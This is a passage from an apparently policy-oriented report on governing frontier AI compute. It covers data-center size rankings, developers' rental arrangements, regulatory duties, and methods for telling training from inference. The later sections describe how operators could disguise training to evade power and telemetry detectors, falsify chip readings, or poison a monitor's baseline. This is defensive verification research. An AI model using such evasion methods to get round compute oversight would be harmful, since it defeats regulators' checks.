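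Google owns more AI compute than any other company, but it owns none of the five largest sites. It misses the list by a small margin. A few days earlier, Epoch AI ranked Google's Pryor (North) site fifth, with 637,000 H100e, and Epoch's figure for Colossus 2 was a quarter lower than it is now.

Google also spreads its chips more widely than the others. In the June 2026 edition of the survey, 17 of the 56 sites were Google's, including some still under construction. The count depends partly on how Epoch AI defines a site, because it usually groups buildings together only if they are less than about 10 kilometres apart. Google's data centers in Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs count as three sites, although they are all in one metropolitan area on the border of Nebraska and Iowa. Together they had about 380,000 H100e in June.

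### Sites with room for the reference run

A ranking of five gives little indication of how many operators a list would have to include. In the site-by-site data that Epoch AI published in June 2026, 19 surveyed sites had at least 145,000 H100e by 11 June. Epoch AI expected six more to reach that size by the end of November, bringing the total to 25.

| Chip owner | Sites by 11 June 2026 | With projections to end of November |
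|---|---|---|
| Google | 4 | 6 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 |
| Microsoft | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon | 3 | 3 |
| SpaceXAI | 2 | 2 |
| Oracle | 1 | 1 |
| CoreWeave | 0 | 2 |
| Fluidstack | 0 | 1 |
| Not named | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 19 | 25 |

The second count leaves out QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa. In June, Epoch AI expected it to open in mid-November with nearly a million H100e, which would have made it the third-largest site, but it isn't among the top five. Other projections were more accurate. Epoch AI reports that Lake Mariner, listed under Fluidstack in the June data, reached 293,000 H100e at the end of October. Adding Meta's Aiken site, which was missing from the June edition, would bring the total to 26. The real number is probably higher, because the survey has grown by 43 sites since June.

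Several sites are close to the threshold, so errors in the estimates affect this count more than the ranking. About 13 sites would remain if all the June estimates were too high by a factor of 1.4, and there would be about 25 if all were too low by the same factor. The number of owners changes less. All six named in June would remain in the first case, and Alibaba, CoreWeave and Fluidstack would join them in the second. Based on chip totals for the end of 2025, up to 37 owners could have had enough hardware for the reference run. The survey so far includes large enough sites for eight owners, plus one site whose chip owner is unnamed.

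A site with enough chips may not be able to use them all as one cluster. Epoch AI says the buildings at a site "may or may not be networked together", and a site may also divide its chips among several customers. Some of the 25 sites could therefore be unable to carry out the reference run as they stand. An owner with several smaller sites, however, might be able to link them.

### Sites outside the United States

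The site with no named chip owner is DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. It had about 280,000 H100e in June, and Epoch AI expected 490,000 by October, enough for three reference runs. In late November Epoch AI put the site's IT power at 473 megawatts, then the fifth-highest in the survey and the highest outside the United States. DayOne has a second surveyed site nearby, at Kempas. A regulator would know which building to inspect at Nusajaya, but it would not be clear who had to comply with a rule for chip owners.

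China's known sites are smaller. In November 2026 Ben Cottier of Epoch AI published a study of Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The site has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The analysts used small details in the images to date when each building opened. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* mentions coloured streaks on the cooling tower fans, which suggest that the blades were turning, and cars parked in front of a newly opened building. By August three buildings were in use, with an estimated 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100 equivalents.

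The Xataka article *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes how Epoch AI checked the site's power capacity. The cooling equipment on four buildings, including one not yet in use, could handle 286 megawatts. The substation can supply 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230, so the three figures roughly agree. Epoch AI estimated from Huawei's sales that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

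The study's figure of 7% for Horinger's share of Colossus 2's compute matches the earlier estimate of 1,112,000 H100e for Colossus 2. With the later estimate of 1,475,000, the share is about 5.5%. The gap in power is much smaller, since Horinger had 18% of Colossus 2's IT power at the time of the study. Huawei's chips provide less compute per megawatt, and at Horinger's ratio of compute to power, a site for the reference run would need about 304 megawatts. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100e in early 2028, slightly less than the reference run would need.

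Estimates for Chinese sites depend heavily on which chips they contain, and Epoch AI has revised some of them sharply. On 6 November it cut its figure for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e because it now assumed a different mix of chips, though its power estimate barely changed. Alibaba's Zhangbei site had about 130,000 H100e in the June data but only about 32,000 in a copy of the September data published by Globaia (2026), all from Nvidia's H20, a slow chip designed to comply with US export controls. If Alibaba has faster chips there than Epoch AI now assumes, Zhangbei could be near the threshold again.

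The first Chinese sites above it may open soon. Epoch AI projects that Wuhu will eventually have 151,000 H100e, and Xataka expects it to reach that level in December 2027. The energy company Envision has opened the first part of its Galaxy campus at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, which has 118 megawatts of power and 48,000 H100e. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* reports that Envision is building the campus for two unnamed internet companies and plans to expand it to as much as 800 megawatts by the end of 2027. At the present ratio of compute to power, the full campus would have about 325,000 H100e.

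### What the images leave out

Satellite images don't show who is using the chips inside a building. Anthropic is publicly known to rent Colossus 1 (the whole site, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*), but many such deals are secret. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists three users of that site, SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, but images can't show how they divide it.

Even the listed owner of a site or its chips can be a guess. In October, Epoch AI listed Meta as the owner of the chips at QTS Cedar Rapids and changed the owner of a site in Ulanqab from VNET to ByteDance, marking both entries as speculative. A regulator could ask the companies directly, but only those under its jurisdiction.

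Some facilities are hard to recognise in satellite images. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, according to Epoch AI. The Federation of American Scientists points out that companies in hot countries such as the UAE may put the substation indoors. Smaller data centers can occupy ordinary buildings in cities. SpaceXAI has about 12,000 chips in a shared building in Atlanta. Epoch AI got this number from documents filed with a local development authority rather than estimating it from the cooling, which also serves other tenants.

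Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power because they reveal little about the type and number of chips or the chips' power draw. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the images can't show the chips, but considers them useful for verifying construction and broadly estimating capacity. The Omaha and Abilene examples support the Federation's view on power. The revisions at Wuhu and Zhangbei show that Heim and Pilz were right to worry about chip type.

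More efficient chips are also shrinking the site needed for the reference run toward the size at which sites become hard to find. The run needs about 185 megawatts of IT power with H100 servers, but only about 104 with the seventh-generation Google TPUs used at Lake Mariner. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* includes sites of roughly 100 megawatts or more when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and warns that smaller sites are harder to find. The next generation of chips could put a site for the reference run below the 100-megawatt threshold.

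### Whether missing sites could change the ranking

If the survey misses about half of the world's AI compute, it could also be missing some of the largest sites. Epoch AI thinks it probably missed few of them, because it looked for the largest sites first. An earlier Epoch AI forecast provides a rough test. In November 2025, when the survey covered only 13 sites, Epoch AI named five that would probably pass a gigawatt of total power in 2026: New Carlisle, Colossus 2, Prometheus, Abilene and a Microsoft site at Fayetteville, which appears to be the one now called Fairwater Atlanta. The survey has since grown to 99 sites, and those five are the largest in it.

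This test would not detect a type of site that Epoch AI's methods always miss, such as a secret government facility. But large sites are hard to hide. Matching the fifth-largest site with Huawei's current chips would take about 1.6 gigawatts at Horinger's ratio, more than Colossus 2 draws. A hidden site with smuggled Nvidia chips would need perhaps 650 megawatts, but filling it would take about half of all the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, even by the highest estimate.

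Much of the missing compute probably belongs to companies already on the list. Google's sites in the June data add up to about 1.7 million H100e, while Google owned around 5 million at the end of 2025. Much of the difference may be in older data centers, since Epoch AI mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. One very large unknown site could put Google in the top five, but a rule that named the largest chip owners would already include Google.

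The number of sites above the reference run is much less certain than the ranking. The September data published by Globaia total about 13.9 million H100e, and Epoch AI estimated its coverage that month at 44%. The missing 17.7 million or so could supply at most 122 more sites of 145,000 H100e each. Under the coverage interval Epoch AI gave in November, that maximum ranges from 27 to about 220. The actual number must be well below the maximum, because much of the missing compute is in smaller installations, but the survey can't show how far below.

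## Which developers use the clusters, and on whose hardware

Satellite images can't confirm who uses a data center, so Epoch AI estimates the leading AI developers' compute from statements about power capacity, cloud bills and its own data on particular sites. The estimates are for the end of 2025, before several of the largest rental deals began.

### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its computing capacity over time as electrical power. It reported having 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI interprets these figures as IT power, but puts the chance that they also include cooling and other overheads at 10%, in which case OpenAI would have fewer chips.

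The number of chips that 1.9 gigawatts can run depends on the chip model. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of models that Nvidia had been selling about a quarter earlier. It divides the added power among the models in proportion to the total power drawn by the chips sold of each model. If Nvidia sold a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s that need 1,000 in one year, the H100s would account for 60% of the total, so Epoch AI would assign them 60% of the power that OpenAI added.

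In Epoch AI's actual figures, an H100 needs about 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A Blackwell GB200 needs about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e. If OpenAI had used only H100s, its capacity at the end of 2025 would have been

1.9×10^9 ÷ 1,453 ≈ 1.31 million H100e,

and if it had used only GB200s,

(1.9×10^9 ÷ 2,090) × 2.53 ≈ 2.30 million H100e.

Epoch AI's median estimate for the real mixture is 1.74 million.

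OpenAI's reported cloud spending provides a check on the estimate from power. Dividing its yearly rate of spending by the price of renting one H100e for a year gives the number of H100e rented. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, from which Epoch AI calculates 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year, close to the power estimate. For the end of 2024 the estimates are further apart, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power method because an annual bill doesn't show how fast OpenAI was spending in December.

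OpenAI, a competitor, estimated in a memo to its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, a figure that Epoch AI warns may be biased. Epoch AI converts this to 1.19 million H100e by assuming that about half of the power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver less compute per megawatt than Anthropic's other chips. Epoch AI's site data make this total plausible, since two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, probably supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs. The spending reports fit less well, since Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, while its power was 74% of OpenAI's according to the memo. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

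For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts from the chips that Google owns. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models accounted for 35% of that half, mainly through business customers who use Gemini, and that DeepMind had 57% of the other half. DeepMind's share of the whole is then

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%.

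Google owned about 4.98 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks 69% of them were running and that DeepMind had about 1.58 million. The estimate for Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI research division, involves a similar guess about the division's share of the company's chips, because Meta also uses AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. For SpaceXAI, Epoch AI adds a small allowance for rented chips to the capacity of the two Colossus sites.

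| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI published these figures at launch. Its documentation gives a slightly higher median for SpaceXAI, 635,000. Even SpaceXAI had enough compute for about four reference runs, if it set aside inference and other research and could use the chips in large clusters. The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most compute.

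### The developers' share of running compute

The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that, of the roughly 20 million H100e chipmakers had sold, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter and about 12 million if it takes two. It concludes that the five developers probably had less than half of the compute in operation.

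If 16 million H100e were running, the five developers' 6.1 million made up 38% of them. If a longer delay meant that only 12 million were running, Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips to give their AI labs. At the low end of Epoch AI's ranges, 55% of Google's chips and 62% of Meta's were in use, so the five developers would have had about 5.6 million H100e, or 47% of the 12 million. Dividing the original 6.1 million by 12 million gives 51%, which would contradict Epoch AI's conclusion, but that calculation leaves out the reduction at Google and Meta.

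Neither percentage includes all the compute that runs these developers' models. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models on its own servers, and the compute it uses for this may amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that counting such services for both OpenAI and Anthropic could add as much as 5 percentage points.

A rule that applied only to the five developers would therefore leave out roughly half or more of running compute. Some of that compute is in the same corporate groups as the developers. If the rule named Google and Meta instead of their AI labs, it would also cover up to 2.7 million H100e that the two companies own and run for other purposes, though Anthropic already rents part of Google's. The rest includes the chips of smaller developers and companies that run openly available models, as well as systems for image generation, biology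 and robotics.

### Who rents from whom

OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic's main suppliers in 2025 were Amazon and Google. DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI mostly use chips owned by their own corporate groups. At the end of 2025, a rule for the seven largest identified owners (the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI) would have covered nearly all the hardware these five developers used.

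A rule for the hyperscalers alone would have covered less. It would have missed the 554,000 H100e at the Colossus sites, or 9% of the five developers' compute, and whatever OpenAI rented from CoreWeave, which owned about 850,000 H100e in all. Assuming that other suppliers were negligible, the rule would therefore have covered between roughly 77% and 91% of the developers' compute.

Anthropic's suppliers became more varied in 2026. The company described its contracts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before offering shares to the public. The following amounts come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

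| Supplier | Hardware | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia chips | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 |
| Nscale | Nvidia chips | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 |
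| Lambda | Nvidia chips | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 |
| AMD | AMD chips | More than $20 billion | Deliveries from 2027 |

Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for about 41% of the $657 billion in the table. This share is only a rough guide to future compute, because some of the amounts are minimums and others are maximums, and the table leaves out another $125–150 billion for TPUs from Google and other providers. But it suggests that a rule for the five hyperscalers could cover much less of Anthropic's compute in a few years than it would have in 2025, when Amazon and Google were its main suppliers. The neoclouds Nscale and Lambda have contracts almost as large as Microsoft's. *Future in motion* (Muppidi and Huang) reports that Anthropic has signed dozens of contracts and expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026.

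The use of a cluster can change quickly while its ownership stays the same. Anthropic began renting Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI in May 2026, in a deal that also included part of Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX, SpaceXAI's parent company, had run into communication delays when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Moving Colossus 1's 276,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 estimates would raise Anthropic's total to about 1.47 million and cut SpaceXAI's to about 340,000.

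The deal has since grown. The original contracts covered about 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*, citing Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November, reports that payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity. Either company can cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

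Large owners also rent from one another. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October 2026. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Microsoft was CoreWeave's largest customer in early 2026, ahead of OpenAI. Meta has signed contracts with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius.

Some chips may belong to companies that a regulator would not recognise as technology companies. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported $36 billion financing in which a company set up for the purpose buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. In a plan called Anthropic Direct, outside partners find the sites and power and manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the compute, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, notes that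 little of this appears as Anthropic's own property: Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

### Who should carry the duty

When different companies own, run and use a cluster, a law has to specify which of them must comply. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, examines how governments could regulate AI through compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power. It treats providers as intermediaries between regulators and developers, with roles in security, record keeping and verification. A provider could verify who a customer is, what type of workload they run and how much compute they use.

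Providers know who pays for their chips and can cut off access. A customer that rented 145,000 H100s for 100 days would stand out in the billing records, whatever it was computing. Providers know less about what a customer is doing. Under the Colossus contracts, for instance, Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data. Each provider also knows only about its own chips. Forlini reports that Anthropic has built software to distribute its workloads among different chips and cloud companies, so no single provider's records would show Anthropic's total computing use.

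Commercial rivalry is another difficulty. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, invest in it and buy its products, but they also compete with it. Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers could learn about its business and its compute needs, and might put their own needs first. A duty to inspect workloads would give them a legal reason to learn more. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking providers only for customer names, chip counts and rental periods, and by getting information about training runs and models directly from developers.

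Developers know what they are training and can test the result, but they don't control the compute that they leave unused or that others use. OpenAI, for example, may be unable to redirect the servers on which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. A rule for the largest developers would also miss a smaller developer that rents a large cluster. Reflection AI, a startup, is paying SpaceX $150 million a month for compute. At the price per chip that Google pays, that amount would rent about 45,000 H100e, slightly more than the reference run would need if it lasted a year. SpaceX would have a record of the contract even if no regulator had Reflection on a list.

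The company that operates the building has physical access, so it is the natural one to admit inspectors and keep intruders out. At DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia, where the owner of the chips is unnamed, a regulator could require DayOne to identify the owner. The operator is just as important if the legal owner is a financing company, which may have no staff who can maintain a safeguard in the hardware.

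These differences are a reason to divide the duties. The owner, or whoever controls the chips on its behalf, should remain responsible for chip counts, location checks and any hardware-enabled mechanisms, because a tenant may leave at 90 days' notice. The developer should report on training runs. The law would still need to make one party responsible when a contract is unclear, since otherwise each could claim the duty was another's.

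### Few owners and few developers

The number of owners and the number of developers can change independently. A hundred startups could all train models on Microsoft's clusters, for example, or Anthropic could rent clusters from a hundred neoclouds.

Epoch AI's finding that five developers use perhaps 40% of running compute doesn't directly support the premise that few operators hold large clusters, because that premise is about who owns or runs the hardware. A government that preferred to regulate developers would need to show that few companies could obtain a large cluster. That is harder to establish, because OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier by renting, and another company with enough money could try to do the same. But if all the large clusters belonged to owners on the list, the new developer would have to rent from one of them, and the rule would apply to the hardware it used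 from the start.

The premise that nobody can combine the remaining chips has to hold for developers as well as owners. An unlisted owner might be too small for a frontier training run, but a developer could rent from several such owners. Anthropic's contracts show that one customer can get capacity from many suppliers, but they don't show that it can join the suppliers' sites into one cluster.

Regulators can more easily identify companies and reach them by law if the largest cluster owners are also the leading developers. The seven largest identified owners and the five leading developers make only nine companies, because DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to two of those owners and SpaceXAI is itself one. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have to be added to the seven owners. A rule that named Anthropic would also cover the chips it rents from Nscale and Lambda, but only for as long as it rents them.

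## Telling training clusters from inference fleets inside one operator

A government could regulate only the clusters that an owner such as Microsoft uses for training. That would cost less, because inference hardware would need no safeguards or inspections. It would also affect fewer customers, since the exempt chips process most people's questions, documents and code. But the exemption is safe only if those chips stay on inference, because an operator that can switch them to training can carry out a frontier run on unregulated hardware.

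### How the two workloads differ

Developers start a large model with pretraining, in which the chips repeat the same step over and over. Each chip runs some examples through the model (the forward pass) and then works backward to calculate how the weights should change (the backward pass). The chips combine their results and update the weights before the next step begins. Inference has no backward pass, which in training takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

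Every training step waits for the slowest chip, so all the chips in the cluster go through each step together. They draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, and the cycle repeats about once a second. In the simulation used in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), power falls by an average of 30% of its peak during each exchange.

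Because the exchange happens so often, a pretraining cluster needs fast links between racks as well as inside them. Nvidia commonly sells its GB200 chips in racks of 72, or about 182 H100e per rack. The reference run would need about 800 of these racks, all working on the same step.

A copy of a model that serves users fits in one rack or a few. Each copy handles requests without needing results from the others, so an operator can put copies in many places. A copy first processes the user's prompt in a short burst of heavy calculation, then generates the answer piece by piece, which draws less power. Serving software adds and removes requests at every step, so the power draw lacks the steady rhythm of pretraining.

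### What blurs the difference

After pretraining, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the computing time.

In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate attempts need a fresh copy of the weights from time to time, and they send back mostly text. They don't need the constant exchange of data that pretraining requires, so they can be in another building. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips for reinforcement learning, with 80,000 generating attempts and 20,000 updating the weights. A rule for tightly linked training clusters might cover only the 20,000, although all 100,000 help produce the same model.

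Pretraining can be split across several clusters instead of running in one tightly linked cluster, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

The same chips can also switch between training and inference. Colossus 1 was a training site for SpaceXAI before Anthropic rented it for inference. Anthropic says it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware reports that the company doesn't disclose how it decides the split. If Anthropic gave a regulator a list of its training clusters, the list might soon be out of date.

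### How companies divide their compute

Financial documents show roughly how much developers spend on research and on serving customers, but not which chips they use for each. OpenAI's reported compute costs for 2024 included $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, which doubles the research figure to $2 billion. It combined research and training because it didn't know how OpenAI distinguishes them. This gives $5 billion for research and development, or 74% of a $6.8 billion total. The documents date from September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter.

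In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million, or 10% of its 2024 R&D compute spending, on the runs that produced finished models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. They also looked at two much smaller Chinese developers that had published accounts before listing their shares, and found that final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. These percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably made up a larger share of the calculations, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

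How much compute a rule for "training" covers depends heavily on how it defines the term. In 2024, it would have covered about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending if training meant only final runs, and 74% if it meant everything OpenAI counts as R&D, including many small experiments. A final run also occupies its cluster for only part of the year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, after which OpenAI could use the chips for other work.

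The split between R&D and serving customers changes quickly too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, with around 900,000 H100e going to R&D. At Anthropic, serving paying customers took at most 44% of compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, while total compute spending rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. Free use of Claude accounted for at most another 7% in 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. Internal use includes Anthropic staff running Claude, which is inference even though the accounts group it with training.

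Google discloses how it divides its machine-learning compute between businesses, not between training and inference. Half goes to Google Cloud, which runs Gemini for business customers and also rents chips to outside developers, who may use them for training. The other half covers both DeepMind's research and consumer Gemini features. Epoch AI identifies three main uses of AI chips at the hyperscalers (renting them out, running in-house AI labs and powering products such as search) and says it is unclear which is the largest.

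Analysts guessed in mid-2025 that 50–60% of Meta's GPUs were used for its recommender systems for posts and advertisements. Epoch AI notes that the guess came from offhand remarks on a podcast. Recommender systems also need training, sometimes on thousands of GPUs, so even a perfect detector of training at Meta would flag the training of advertising models.

### Moving a fifth of the inference fleet

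Suppose that half of OpenAI's 1.743 million H100e served inference at the end of 2025. Moving a fifth of that half to training would free

1,743,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 174,000 H100e,

which is more than the 145,000 needed for the reference run. Given Epoch AI's 90% interval for the whole fleet, a fifth of the inference half could be anywhere from 125,000 to 219,000. At the bottom of that range, OpenAI would have to move 23% rather than 20%. If it could wait a year for the run to finish, 40,000 H100s would do, or less than 5% of the inference half at the central estimate.

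OpenAI would lose sales by moving the chips if its customers were already using all of them. Anthropic has said that demand for its models exceeds the compute it has, and OpenAI may be in a similar position. But a growing company can train on new chips without cutting its existing service. OpenAI added an average of about 113,000 H100e a month during 2025, so less than six weeks of new deliveries would have been enough for the reference run. It could have trained on those chips for 100 days before putting them on inference.

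Networking is a bigger obstacle, because the 174,000 H100e might be spread across dozens of places, or be in buildings where the links between racks are too slow for pretraining. The obstacle is smaller at a very large site that handles both training and inference. Stargate Abilene, where OpenAI uses the chips, had about 1 million H100e in late 2026. If its buildings have fast links to one another, OpenAI could assign a seventh of the site to a reference run without rewiring it.

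OpenAI could also take chips from its experiments. The half of its compute used for R&D was enough for about six reference runs, and a rule that covered only clusters for final runs would exclude most of that half.

### Checking the network and the operator's declarations

An operator could limit its inference chips largely to inference by giving them fast network links inside each rack and slow ones between racks. Inspectors could check the switches and cables without seeing any customer's data, and upgrading the links between hundreds of racks would take time and new equipment.

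Network traffic could provide further evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that frontier training might be recognisable from the number of chips involved, their steady use at close to full speed and the pattern of communication among them. Instruments in the chips or network switches could measure these. The paper gives no accuracy figure for these possible indicators.

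The main weakness of relying on network layout is that chips connected by slow links could still contribute to training by generating attempts for reinforcement learning. Operators also have legitimate reasons to install fast links everywhere, since one copy of a large model may need several racks and a flexible building is easier to rent out.

A regulator could instead ask the operator to declare what each group of chips is doing. Declarations cost little and can include details that no outside instrument would detect, such as which model a run is meant to improve. But an operator can omit whatever it wants to hide, so the regulator needs a way to check.

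In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, answering prompts or training. He then fitted a model only to the permitted activity, which was idle time and inference. The model scores each five-second stretch by how little it resembles that activity, and an alarm starts when three of five consecutive stretches score too high. This approach doesn't need examples of forbidden training, so the regulator doesn't have to guess how someone might disguise it.

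The check flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. In a separate test, he inserted 188 bursts of training into ordinary inference, the shortest lasting about five seconds. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

These results depend on a good recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A regulator would notice that failure. But if the operator runs training during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept it and then miss hidden training without any visible sign. Inference fleets also change often, and each new model or serving program might need a new recording. Kimpson's tests used one chip and a model with 168 million weights,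 which is tiny by frontier standards.

### Recognising training from power and other readings

Other researchers have built classifiers that learn from examples to tell training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-center chip.

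Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used an external probe on one H200, as Kimpson later did. They took 10 million samples a second and recorded 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI tasks. The clearest sign of training was the moment when the chip updates the weights. Kimpson, Baker and Graham instead modelled a power meter for a whole facility and looked for the rhythm of pretraining, which repeats roughly once a second. Their method has to track this rhythm as it drifts, because overheated chips and congested links change the length of each step.

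All three groups also tried to defeat their own detectors by disguising training.

| Study | Signal | Main result | Result against the hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from the chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a facility | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | As little as 27% detected in five minutes, but at least 87% over a day |

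The percentages aren't directly comparable. Accuracy is the share of all workloads that the classifier labels correctly, while the detection rates count only training.

False alarms would be a serious problem in a large fleet. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mislabelled 3.06% of non-training work as training. If a regulator applied it once to 100,000 chips, all serving customers, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them. Repeated checks would remove many of these errors if they were random, but chips running the same software would probably keep producing the same error.

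The chip's own readings are also trustworthy only if the party being checked can't alter them. A cloud company that wants to know whether a customer is training can read them directly, because the customer doesn't control the underlying machine. But an owner who wants to deceive a regulator can falsify them unless the chip contains a tamper-proof mechanism to prevent it. External probes avoid this weakness, but they require physical access and, in Gargiulo and Kulp's view, probably continuous monitoring on site. It also isn't clear how well a detector developed on an H200 would work on a TPU or a Trainium chip.

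A facility meter would be much easier to install, since one instrument could cover thousands of chips, but the evidence for it is weaker because it comes entirely from simulation. In the simulated facility, the main workload uses 90% of the AI hardware's peak power and is either all training or all inference. That resembles an operator converting a whole inference site more than it resembles the OpenAI example, in which the run might use a seventh of a site while the rest continued to serve customers. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that other equipment with a similar rhythm would set off the detector.

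Even a detector that sometimes fails can force an operator to use more time or compute to hide training. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by 28–69%. In small-scale experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise required 93–267% more compute to train a model to the same standard. If the same increase applied to a frontier run, the reference run would need between 280,000 and 532,000 H100e instead of 145,000. OpenAI would have to move 32–61% of its inference chips to the run, which its customers would almost certainly notice.

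None of these detectors would be enough for a regulator. A chip-level classifier can detect that a chip is training, but not whether the chip is part of a student's project or a run on 145,000 chips. The largest machines that Rahman and Tajdari tested had eight data-center GPUs. To measure the size of a run, the regulator would have to combine results from many chips with records of which ones were exchanging data. Chips that generate attempts for reinforcement learning would also probably look like chips running ordinary inference, because they do the same work.

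Measuring physical signals also puts privacy at risk. Rahman and Tajdari's readings don't include model weights or customer data, but Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered parts of a model, and even users' text, from chips' physical signals. A regulator that recorded detailed signals from an inference fleet would have to protect the recordings, and collecting them would give up some of the privacy that makes a training-only rule attractive.

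### Chips that can only do inference

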